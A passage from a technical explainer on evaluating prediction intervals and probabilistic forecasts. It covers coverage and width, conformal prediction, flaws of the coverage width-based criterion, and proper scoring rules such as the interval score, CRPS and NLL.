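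The persistence method predicts that wind speed will equal the latest observation and uses its 19 most recent errors for the spread. The autoregressive method fits a statistical model to past wind speeds at the site. The regime-switching space–time (RST) method also uses readings from two nearby weather towers and fits a separate model to each type of weather.

| Method | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 90% | Width, 50% (m/s) | Width, 90% (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
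|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| RST | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The RST method's 90% intervals were 19% narrower than the autoregressive method's, but they also contained fewer outcomes. This slight overconfidence explains only a small part of the difference in width. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, widening the RST intervals by about 5% would bring their coverage to 90%, and their mean width would still be only 5.6 m/s.

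The table also shows why checking coverage and width at one level may not be enough. The autoregressive method had the best coverage at 90% but the worst at 50%, where its intervals were too wide. Persistence had narrower 50% intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90% intervals.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend showing the spread of interval widths in a sharpness diagram, an idea they take from Bremnes. The diagram has a box plot for each method and level, marking the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of width. At Stateline, the widths varied most for persistence and least for the autoregressive method. The autoregressive method estimates its spread from a sliding 40-day period, so its intervals cannot adjust to changes in predictability from hour to hour. Much of the variation for persistence may be noise, because the ends of each 90% interval are estimated from only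 19 errors. A sharpness diagram does not show whether the wider intervals occur in the less predictable hours.

### What coverage adds to ECE

Coverage at many levels gives the same information as the central-interval version of ECE before averaging, and the PIT histogram already contains it. Gneiting and colleagues call their own coverage table redundant because, in a PIT histogram with 20 bins, the 90% coverage is the share of cases in the middle 18. Most of the new information from reporting coverage and width therefore comes from width.

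Reporting coverage at a chosen level shows the direction of the error, which ECE loses by taking absolute values.

It also applies to the level that matters to the user. An engineer who designs a flood barrier around a 95% interval has little interest in how well the 30% intervals perform. Suppose an evaluator checks central intervals at 19 levels, from 5% to 95%. The 95% intervals contain 88% of outcomes, the 90% intervals contain 86%, and the other 17 levels are exactly right. The ECE is

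(0.07 + 0.04) / 19 ≈ 0.006.

This score is below the null value of about 0.010 for 1,000 cases, even though outcomes fall outside the 95% intervals more than twice as often as they should. On an actual test set of 1,000 cases, noise at the other levels would raise the average score to about 0.015, which is still below the 0.018 that one perfect model in twenty exceeds. Checking the 95% intervals directly would easily reveal the fault, because their coverage is off by 7 percentage points, about ten times the standard error.

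That standard error is easy to calculate. If the cases are independent, the number of outcomes inside their intervals follows a binomial distribution, so the formula is the same as for the share below a quantile. For intervals with the right coverage c, the standard error is

√(c(1 − c)/n).

The table gives it in percentage points.

| Test cases | 50% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
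| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

With 1,000 cases, a calibrated model's 90% intervals will usually contain between 88% and 92% of outcomes. Two models with coverages of 89.5% and 90.5% are therefore practically tied. Unlike ENCE, coverage doesn't require the evaluator to choose a number of bins.

The formula fails when observed coverage is 100%, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson method avoids this problem. With a continuity correction, it gives a 95% confidence interval from 95.4% to 100% when all 100 outcomes are inside their intervals. Neither method accounts for correlation between cases.

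### Heavy-tailed errors

Coverage also has an advantage over measures based on squared errors, such as ENCE, when a few errors are extremely large. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined two such statistics over whole test sets:

- the relative calibration error (RCE), which is (RMV − RMSE)/RMV and should be 0
- the mean squared standardized error (ZMS), which should be 1.

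The RCE and the ZMS both test whether the stated standard deviations are the right size on average, so they should usually agree. Pernot applied them to nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science, using bootstrap confidence intervals to decide whether each dataset passed. The two tests disagreed on five. For the QM9 molecular energies, the RCE was −0.26, meaning the RMSE was 26% larger than the stated uncertainty, but the ZMS was 0.97, close to its ideal value of 1.

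The disagreement arises because a few very large stated uncertainties can dominate the RMV, and a few very large errors can dominate the RMSE. The ZMS is less sensitive because it divides each error by its own uncertainty, but heavy tails can still affect it. In one simulation, Pernot generated perfectly calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases with errors from very heavy-tailed t-distributions. The bootstrap intervals should have included the correct value for 95% of the datasets. In the most extreme setting, with 2.1 degrees of freedom, they did so for only about 65%, so the test would have rejected about a third of the perfectly calibrated models. The intervals became unreliable below about 6 degrees of freedom.

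Pernot concluded that prediction intervals were the most promising alternative, and tested this idea in a second paper, *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024). He used 33 datasets of materials properties published by Jacobs and colleagues. The models were random forests that output a standard deviation for each prediction. He built each 95% interval from 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, then counted how many outcomes fell inside.

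An outcome 100 standard deviations from the prediction affects coverage no more than one 3 standard deviations away. In one of the datasets, five outlying errors among 5,905 cases led to a ZMS of about 820. The same five errors could lower coverage by at most 0.08 percentage points.

The factor of 1.96 comes from the Gaussian distribution, but it also gives about 95% coverage for many distributions with heavier tails. A t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, has 77% of its probability within 1 standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for a Gaussian, but both have 95.0% within 1.96 standard deviations. For a fixed standard deviation, heavier-tailed distributions have more probability both near the centre and far from it, and the two effects almost cancel at 1.96 standard deviations. Pernot found that coverage stays within half a percentage point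 of 95% for all t-distributions with more than 3 degrees of freedom.

A dataset passed if the Wilson confidence interval for its coverage overlapped the range from 94.5% to 95.5%. Pernot set aside datasets whose tails were too heavy for a reliable test.

| Test | Passed | Failed | Tails too heavy to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| ZMS | 13 | 4 | 16 |

The coverage test could be used on six more datasets, five of which passed. Both tests were usable on 17 datasets and agreed on 13. The five datasets that failed the coverage test had slightly too many outcomes inside their intervals, but at most 97%, which Pernot considers possibly acceptable.

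Passing this test is evidence that the standard deviations are about the right size, but not that the errors are Gaussian. When Pernot used intervals of 1 standard deviation on either side of the prediction, all 33 datasets had coverage above the target.

Pernot could not use coverage on the ten remaining datasets because it required converting standard deviations into intervals. This step is unnecessary when a model outputs quantiles directly. The number of outcomes inside the intervals is then binomial for independent cases, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

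### Conformal prediction

Some methods achieve the right average coverage by design. Conformal prediction, for example, adjusts a trained model's intervals using held-out cases, called the calibration set. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for symbolic regression, describes the common version, which splits the data in two.

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute error for each of the n cases in the calibration set.
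3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, extend the interval by this amount on either side of the prediction.

With 99 calibration cases, the method uses the 90th smallest error. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) derives the guarantee from an argument about ranks. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model.

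A poor model still gets the guaranteed coverage, but its intervals are wide because its errors are large. Small calibration sets also cause wide intervals. To guarantee 90% coverage with nine calibration cases, the method has to use the largest error. With fewer than nine, the interval has to be infinitely wide.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data and the new cases. Coverage can fall below 90% at a particular input, or for inputs unlike the calibration data. Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 calibration cases, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a long-run coverage of 87% would not be unusual. Exchangeability can also fail, for example when a model calibrated on summer temperatures is used to forecast winter ones.

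When several methods guarantee the same coverage, coverage does little to distinguish them, so researchers compare interval widths. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) treats the coverage level as a requirement and ranks the methods that meet it by expected length alone.

Intervals with the same overall coverage can differ substantially in width. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on unsettled days, and both kinds of day are equally common. The simple method above uses one width for every day, which is about 7.69 with plenty of data. These intervals contain nearly every outcome on calm days and 80% on unsettled days. Correct intervals for each kind of day would be 3.29 and 9.87 wide. Their average width is 6.58, which is 14% smaller for the same overall coverage.

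Conformalized quantile regression, which *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) credits to Romano and colleagues, can gain much of this advantage. The model predicts a lower and an upper quantile for each case, and the conformal step then moves both ends of every interval outwards or inwards by the same amount. If the model has learned which days are unsettled, its intervals are already wider on those days.

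Recalibration has a similar effect on ECE. In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) note that a version of quantile recalibration has a conformal guarantee at every level. With N calibration cases, the probability that an outcome is at or below its recalibrated α-quantile is ⌈α(N + 1)⌉/(N + 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 999 cases, this is within 0.001 of α. Any method that ends with this step should therefore have a low ECE. Interval width can help distinguish such methods, although *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that shorter intervals are not always better, even at equal coverage.

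## When do coverage and interval width mislead?

In the previous section's example of calm and unsettled days, the correct 90% intervals were narrower on average than fixed-width intervals with the same coverage. But correct intervals are not always the narrowest possible with that coverage. Suppose the outcomes are Gaussian with mean 0, and the inputs reveal which half of the cases is easy (standard deviation 1) and which half is hard (standard deviation 3).

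### The narrowest intervals

At the ends of the correct intervals, the density of the outcomes (the probability per unit of width) is 0.103 in easy cases and 0.034 in hard ones, so a little extra width covers three times as many outcomes in an easy case as in a hard one. A forecaster can lengthen the easy intervals by 0.1 and shorten the hard ones by about 0.3, which reduces the mean width by 0.1 and keeps average coverage at 90%.

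The forecaster can keep doing this until the density is the same at the ends of every interval. Suppose an interval runs from −h to h, and let f be the density of the outcomes. Moving both ends outwards by a tiny amount d adds 2d to the width and 2d × f(h) to the coverage, so each unit of added width adds f(h) of coverage. If f(h) differs between easy and hard cases, the forecaster can lower the mean width without changing average coverage by widening the intervals where f(h) is higher and narrowing the others. The mean width is therefore at its minimum only when f(h) is equal in both groups.

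Let z₁ and z₂ be the half-widths in easy and hard cases, measured in standard deviations. Equal density means that φ(z₁) = φ(z₂)/3, where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and this simplifies to

z₁² − z₂² = 2 ln 3.

Together with the requirement of 90% average coverage, this gives z₁ = 2.04 and z₂ = 1.41.

| Intervals | Width, easy | Width, hard | Mean width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
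|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.29 | 9.87 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrowest | 4.09 | 8.45 | 6.27 | 96% | 84% |
| One fixed width | 7.69 | 7.69 | 7.69 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Anyone who compared only average coverage and mean width would choose the narrowest intervals over the correct ones. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) derives the same condition for a single forecast: the shortest interval with a given coverage has equal density at its two ends.

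The effect can be much larger. Suppose 95% of cases are ordinary, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% are hard, with a standard deviation of 20. The correct intervals have a mean width of 6.41, while the narrowest set averages 3.68 because it gives the hard cases intervals of zero width. Its intervals contain 94.7% of outcomes in the ordinary cases and none in the hard ones, which are probably where a user most needs a warning.

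The narrowest set of intervals would suit a user who loses the same amount for every unit of width and gains the same amount from every outcome that falls inside its interval, but not someone who relies on the stated 90% for a particular forecast.

### Forecasts sharper than the ideal

The narrowest intervals have the right average coverage only at the 90% level. The sharper-than-ideal forecasts by Gneiting and colleagues in the previous section had it at every level. The same construction works for the two groups above. Let G₁ be the true distribution in hard cases and G₂ the true distribution in easy ones, and choose a number a between 1 and 3, such as √3. The forecasts are

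- hard cases: F₁(y) = ½G₁(y) + ½G₂(y/a)
- easy cases: F₂(y) = F₁(ay).

The forecast for easy cases is the forecast for hard cases shrunk by a factor of a. If q is the forecast's p-quantile in hard cases, its p-quantile in easy cases is q/a. The shares of outcomes at or below these quantiles are G₁(q) and G₂(q/a). Their average is F₁(q), which equals p, so the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform.

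With a = √3, the 90% intervals have a mean width of 6.35, compared with 6.58 for the ideal forecaster. They contain 98% of outcomes in easy cases and 82% in hard ones.

Comparing the average stated variance with the mean squared error reveals this fault. Any forecaster's mean squared error is at least as large as the average true variance, so if its average stated variance is lower than the average true variance, its mean squared error must exceed its average stated variance. Here the average stated variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 5. The comparison needs only pooled data, but it cannot be made for models that output intervals without a variance.

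Gneiting and colleagues could rule out calibrated forecasts with a smaller variance than the true distributions have on average only for a forecaster who always issues the same distribution. If that distribution is calibrated, it is the average of the true distributions. Its variance is then their average variance plus the variance of their means, so it cannot be smaller than their average variance.

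*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (Pal, 2009) offers a proof that the same limit holds for every forecaster with uniform PIT values. The example above contradicts that claim. The proof assumes that a PIT value is independent of the case it came from, but in the example most PIT values near 0 and 1 come from hard cases.

Pal published a counterexample the following year, and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) describes it. One version uses exponentially distributed waiting times. In half the cases, the outcome is the later of two independent waiting times with rate 1. In the other half, it is the earlier of two with rate 2. The forecaster always states the distribution of a single waiting time with the rate for that case. The share of outcomes below the stated p-quantile is p² in the first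 half and 2p − p² in the second, which average to p. The average stated variance is 0.625, and the average true variance is 0.656.

A natural remedy is to also require marginal calibration, which means that the average of the predictive distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues did not know whether a forecaster who met both conditions could still be sharper than the ideal one. Forecasters other than the ideal and climatological ones can meet both conditions, although Machete argues otherwise. For example, a forecaster can issue the true distribution in some cases and, in each of the rest, the average of the true distributions across those remaining cases. Pohle reports a proof of the sharpness principle under a stricter condition, auto-calibration.

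Which forecaster is sharper can also depend on the measure of sharpness. In another of Machete's examples, outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1, and a calibrated forecaster alternates between two distributions. One puts half its probability on the lowest third of the range, the other puts half on the highest third, and each spreads the rest evenly. Compared with the ideal forecaster's distribution, both have 3% larger variance, lower entropy (a measure of how spread out the probability is), and central intervals of the same width at every level.

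### Conditional coverage

Conditional coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome, given the input. In the two-group example, the correct intervals have 90% conditional coverage for every input, but the narrowest and fixed-width intervals don't have it for any. Most papers report average coverage, which can't distinguish the correct intervals from the other two kinds.

No method can guarantee useful conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved in 2012 that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input for every possible data distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected width at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. No matter how many cases the method learns from, a region around a new input might contain none of them, and outcomes there could be anywhere, so only an extremely wide interval can guarantee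 coverage.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% average coverage. Only 0.5% of all cases are then misses, so even if every miss fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better when inputs are continuous. Any method that meets the guarantee must produce intervals that are, on average, at least as wide as the narrowest ones with 99.5% average coverage. With the spreads in the two-group example, the mean width would be at least 11.0 instead of 6.58.

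These proofs concern guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. A good model can still come close to the right conditional coverage, and test data can reveal large failures.

The simplest check is to split the test cases by interval width. In the example, the narrowest set of intervals would have 96% coverage in its narrower half and 84% in its wider half. With 500 cases in each half, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points if coverage were correct, so the problem would be obvious. The fixed-width intervals, like the constant uncertainty for the weather stations earlier, have to be split by inputs instead. Their coverage would be nearly 100% for easy cases and 80% for hard ones.

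Checking many small groups can produce false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated model's 1,000 test cases fall into 20 groups of 50, the lowest group coverage for its 90% intervals will average about 81.5%. An evaluator who reports only the worst group should compare its coverage with 81.5% instead of 90%.

Braun and colleagues' 2025 method trains a classifier to predict whether each interval will contain its outcome, and it does not require the evaluator to choose groups. If the classifier is scored by squared error, it can improve on always predicting 90% by at most the mean squared gap between conditional coverage and 90%. This maximum is 0.0035 for the narrowest intervals and 0.010 for the fixed-width ones. An evaluator with a weak classifier or a small test set could miss a gain as small as 0.0035.

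In a time series, runs of misses are another warning sign. Suppose easy and hard periods each last for many days. With the fixed-width intervals, nearly all misses happen in hard periods, so the chance of another miss the day after a miss is about 20% instead of 10%. *Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticized researchers for testing only overall coverage, which implicitly assumes that errors always have the same spread. It developed a framework for testing conditional coverage. For forecasts one step ahead, each outcome should have the same chance of being inside its interval, whatever happened before.

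Wibbeke and colleagues describe a method by Sluijterman and colleagues that directly estimates coverage at individual points. It requires knowing the function that generated the data, as we do when the data are simulated.

### Correct intervals with different widths

Two forecasters who know the same distribution can issue correct 90% intervals of different widths. For an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1, the central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 and is 2.94 wide. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30, so the central interval is 28% wider. Comparing widths is therefore fair only if the forecasters use the same type of interval.

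A forecast with two separate peaks has a similar problem. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be near 0 or near 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The central 90% interval is 10.3 wide and consists mostly of values that almost never occur. Two short ranges with a total length of 0.66 would also contain the outcome 90% of the time. Machete notes that a forecast concentrated on two peaks can have wider intervals than a more spread-out forecast with one peak.

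Coverage can also mislead when the outcome is a count. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives an example in which the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Both 0 and 1 are valid 10% quantiles, and both 2 and 3 are valid 90% quantiles, so there are four correct central 80% intervals, with coverage ranging from 80% to 100%.

| Interval | Width | Coverage |
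|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 90% |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 90% |
| 0 to 3 | 3 | 100% |

With enough data, a test for exactly 80% coverage would reject three of these correct answers. A test for at least 80% coverage would accept all four, but Brehmer and Gneiting point out that such a test could never detect intervals that are too wide.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Comparing models is easier with one number than with two, so researchers have tried to merge coverage and width. A well-known attempt is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011. Wibbeke and colleagues give it in this form:

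CWC = W × (1 + exp(η(c − ĉ))) if ĉ is below c

CWC = W otherwise

Here W is the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes, c is the nominal level and ĉ is the observed coverage. The evaluator sets the severity of the penalty by choosing a positive number η. Lower scores are better. With η = 50 and 90% intervals, the penalty multiplies the width as follows.

| Coverage | Width multiplied by |
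|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 |
| 89.9% | 2.05 |
| 89% | 2.65 |
| 85% | 13.2 |
| 80% | 149 |

The jump at 90% makes the score unstable. With 1,000 test cases, a single extra miss can more than double it. A perfectly calibrated model has coverage below 90% on nearly half of such test sets, so two equally good models can easily receive very different scores.

If every interval has zero width, W is zero and so is the CWC, whatever the penalty. Intervals that contain no outcomes therefore get a perfect score. The width has to be practically zero to get a score this good, because with no coverage the multiplier is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. An algorithm that adjusts interval widths gradually may never reach zero width, but a sound criterion should not have its best value there.

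*Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* (Pinson and Tastu, 2014) describes a more serious problem, which occurs even when coverage is exactly right. In its example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so most are near the two ends. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966. A second forecaster ignores the data, giving the interval from 0 to 1 in a random 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the other 10%. This forecaster's coverage is 90% and mean width is 0.9, so the CWC is 0.9, which is lower and therefore better than the correct interval's.

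Reporting coverage and width separately does not solve this problem, since the second forecaster has the right coverage and a smaller mean width. Mixing wide intervals with empty ones reduces the mean width here because the correct interval has to cross the middle of the range, where few outcomes fall. If every case has the same Gaussian distribution, mixing increases the mean width at the same coverage, because the density falls towards the ends of the interval. If the outcomes are Gaussian but their spread varies, CWC favours the narrowest intervals from the two-group example over the correct ones.

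Some researchers have also used CWC to train models. *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024) describes a neural-network method that uses the multiplicative form as its training loss. Poor incentives in the criterion could then affect the intervals as well as their evaluation.

Adding the penalty to the width, instead of multiplying the two, means that zero-width intervals no longer get a perfect score. It doesn't change the result of Pinson and Tastu's example, because both forecasters there have 90% coverage and so receive no penalty.

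The documentation for MAPIE, a software library for prediction intervals, describes another version, in which higher scores are better:

(1 − mean width) × exp(−η(ĉ − c)²)

This score has no jump at the nominal level, and a positive η penalizes coverage that is too high or too low. Higher scores are now better, and with a large η, zero-width intervals score close to zero. But Pinson and Tastu's second forecaster would score 0.10, better than the 0.034 for the correct intervals.

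The formula also requires outcomes scaled so that the mean width is below 1. If the mean width is 6.58, the first factor is negative, so a larger coverage error raises the score towards zero and looks like an improvement. MAPIE's documentation suggests negative values of η for users who value high coverage, but these reward any departure from the nominal level, including coverage that is far too low.

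### A fixed price for width

A simpler way to combine the two is to charge a fixed price λ per unit of width and subtract 1 whenever the interval contains the outcome:

loss = λ × width − 1 if the outcome is inside

loss = λ × width if it is outside

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, found that linear combinations of this kind can produce paradoxical results. For a Gaussian outcome, the interval with the lowest expected loss ends where the density equals λ. With λ = 0.049, the best intervals for standard deviations of 1 and 3 are therefore the narrowest ones from the two-group example. The next table extends the calculation to larger standard deviations.

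| Standard deviation | Correct 90% width | Width with the lowest expected loss | Coverage of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 4.09 | 96% |
| 3 | 9.87 | 8.45 | 84% |
| 6 | 19.7 | 9.27 | 56% |
| 8 | 26.3 | 2.33 | 12% |
| 9 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

As the outcome becomes less predictable, the best-scoring interval first grows too slowly and then shrinks. Above a standard deviation of about 8.1, the density is below λ even at the centre of the distribution, so an interval of any width adds more to the width penalty than it gains in coverage. The forecaster then scores best by naming a single point, which expresses complete certainty about the least predictable outcomes.

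Casella and colleagues studied intervals for an unknown mean, where the same thing happens to the standard Student's t interval. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) explains that an interval can have a lower expected loss than Student's if it has zero length whenever the sample standard deviation is large enough.

One suggested remedy is to replace the width with a function of it that levels off, such as width/(width + k) for a positive constant k. This function never reaches 1, so an extremely wide interval is penalized little more than a very wide one, and a single point is no longer the best choice for a Gaussian outcome. However, the best interval for a Gaussian outcome then has at least 94% coverage for every k and every standard deviation, so the loss is unsuitable for evaluating 90% intervals. *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation* (2012)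 proposes a different modification that restores the usual interval for a mean, but advises against generalizing it to other problems.

Askanazi and colleagues explain why choosing a better formula does not solve the problem. Under a smooth loss that depends only on an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome, the best interval has equal density at its ends, as the shortest interval should, but its coverage depends on both the loss's constants and the outcome's distribution. For example, with a fixed penalty λ per unit of width, the best interval has 90% coverage only if λ is 0.103 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.034 for a standard deviation of 3. An evaluator would need to know the true distribution of every case to set the right penalty.

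They also consider accepting only forecasters with at least the nominal coverage and then choosing the one with the narrowest intervals. This avoids having to decide how much extra width a gain in coverage justifies, but it cannot rank two forecasters who both fall slightly short. With a nominal level of 90%, it also rejects a forecaster with 89.9% coverage, however useful the intervals are.

A softer version penalizes each percentage point of missing coverage by the same amount and uses the logarithm of width, so differences in width count as percentages. For a 95% interval with a Gaussian outcome, giving up one point of coverage narrows the interval by about 4%, so the penalty has to be larger than that. The right penalty again depends on the distribution. Askanazi and colleagues also note that forecasters who knew this rule would report intervals of zero width, because the logarithm of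 zero is minus infinity.

### Why no score rewards the shortest interval

Askanazi and colleagues left open whether any loss could reliably reward forecasters for reporting the shortest interval with the required coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that no loss can do this for several broad classes of distributions. One of their proofs uses an earlier example by Frongillo and Kash, which is given here for 90% intervals.

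1. Distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1.
2. Distribution B spreads 90% evenly between 0 and 2 and the other 10% in the same way as A. Its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.
3. Any mixture of A and B also has 0 to 2 as its shortest 90% interval, because some of the 90% now lies between 1 and 2.
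4. Suppose a score has its lowest expected value only at the shortest interval. Under A, the interval from 0 to 1 must then score better than the interval from 0 to 2. Under B, it must score worse.
5. The difference between the two expected scores changes linearly with the share of B in the mixture. It must therefore be zero for some mixture, so both intervals score equally well there. But only 0 to 2 is correct for that mixture, which contradicts the assumption in step 4.

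For practical purposes, no general way is known to reward forecasters for reporting their true shortest intervals. The problem is unsolved for some important distributions with positive density everywhere, including mixtures of Gaussians.

Fixing the width in advance avoids this obstacle. If every forecaster must give an interval 4 °C wide, the share of outcomes inside is a sound basis for comparison, because a forecaster does best by choosing the 4 °C range with the highest probability. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this share is essentially the only suitable score for fixed-width intervals. But such intervals no longer show how uncertainty varies from case to case.

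Central intervals can vary in width and still have suitable scores, because their ends are quantiles at known levels. Brehmer and Gneiting therefore recommend them over shortest intervals, while Askanazi and colleagues suggest replacing interval forecasts with full predictive distributions.

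## Could one proper scoring rule replace the pair?

The interval score, which some papers call the Winkler score, combines the width of a central interval with a penalty for missing the outcome. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

The distance is zero when the outcome is inside the interval. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so a miss of 1 °C adds as much to the score as 20 °C of extra width.

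On the fifth of the invented days in the first section, the 90% interval was 4.93 °C wide and the temperature was 0.23 °C below its lower end, which gives a score of about 9.6 °C. The other four temperatures fell inside their intervals, so their scores are the interval widths. The average score over the five days is 7.18 °C.

### Why correct intervals score best

With a fixed penalty per unit of width, the best interval depended on the density at its ends, but under the interval score it depends on the probability of a miss beyond each end. Moving the upper end outwards by a tiny amount d adds d to the width. It also shortens every miss above the interval by d, which lowers the expected penalty for misses by (2/α) × d times the probability of such a miss. The two changes cancel when that probability is α/2, and the same holds at the lower end. Chung and colleagues derive this condition by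 differentiating the expected score. The best 90% interval therefore runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, whatever the distribution.

The next table gives scores for the intervals from the example with easy cases (standard deviation 1) and hard ones (standard deviation 3). All four sets have 90% average coverage.

| Intervals | Mean width | Score, easy | Score, hard | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
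| Correct | 6.58 | 4.13 | 12.38 | 8.25 |
| Narrowest | 6.27 | 4.39 | 12.77 | 8.58 |
| Sharper than ideal, with uniform PIT values | 6.35 | 4.78 | 13.05 | 8.92 |
| One fixed width | 7.69 | 7.69 | 13.37 | 10.53 |

The correct intervals rank third by mean width but first by interval score. The gap of 0.33 between the first two rows is small, but an evaluator could detect it with 1,000 outcomes. If both sets of intervals are scored on the same outcomes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.11.

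The score also corrects the ranking in Pinson and Tastu's example, where a forecaster who ignored the data beat the correct interval on the coverage width-based criterion. The correct interval scores 0.98, better than the other forecaster's 1.65, because that forecaster's empty intervals miss by a wide margin.

### Pinball loss, CRPS and negative log-likelihood

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. If the predicted quantile at level τ is q, the loss for an outcome y is

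τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

The pinball loss for the 95% quantile is 0.95 per degree when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 per degree when it is below. The expected loss is lowest when the prediction is the true quantile. An interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole predictive distribution. It compares the cumulative distribution function F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

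CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The result equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. It is in the units of the outcome and reduces to the absolute error for a single-value forecast. Gneiting and colleagues also give a form for forecasts made of random samples, which is the average distance from a sample to the outcome minus half the average distance between two samples.

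Negative log-likelihood (NLL), or the logarithmic score, is −ln f(y), where f is the predictive density and y is the outcome. It depends only on the density at y, so it doesn't measure how close the rest of the predicted distribution was to y.

All of these rules are proper, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. The table gives expected scores when the outcome is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

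| Gaussian forecast | 90% interval score | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.13 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Standard deviation halved | 6.27 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 6.58 | 0.66 | 1.74 |
| Mean too high by 1 | 6.45 | 0.84 | 1.92 |

The interval score gives its worst score to the forecast with doubled spread, CRPS to the biased forecast, and NLL to the forecast with halved spread. Someone choosing between imperfect models therefore also has to choose a rule, and that choice should reflect which errors do the most harm.

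### Outliers

Suppose a model's Gaussian forecasts are correct, except that one outcome in 1,000 lies 100 standard deviations above its predicted mean, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. Coverage changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. The mean CRPS rises by about 18%, the mean 90% interval score rises by 48%, and the mean NLL rises from 1.42 to 6.42. Pinball loss for the 95% quantile rises by 90%, but it would rise by only 5% if the outliers were equally far below the mean.

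When the outcome is far from the forecast, CRPS grows by about 1 for each further unit of distance, and the 90% interval score grows by 20. A Gaussian NLL grows with the square of the distance. NLL grows more slowly if the forecast has heavy tails, and it is infinite if the forecast gives the outcome zero density. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports such a case, in which one solar flare forecaster's mean logarithmic score was infinite.

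Capping the score would limit the damage. FluSight, a flu forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cut off its logarithmic score at −10, but Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the truncated score is no longer proper.

They also show that taking distance from the outcome into account can reverse a ranking. Forecast F for the number of hospital beds needed has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31. Forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means. F has the better NLL, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider spread and heavier tail make 190 slightly less improbable. G has the better weighted average of interval scores, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would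 have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was more useful here. NLL may suit a user for whom badly misjudging a single risk would have very serious consequences.

### Similar scores, different faults

The three wrong forecasts in the table have interval scores between 6.27 and 6.58, but they need different corrections. Splitting the score into its terms shows which correction each forecast needs. If the outcome is below the interval, the forecast was too high, so the penalty counts as overprediction.

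| Gaussian forecast | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.29 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
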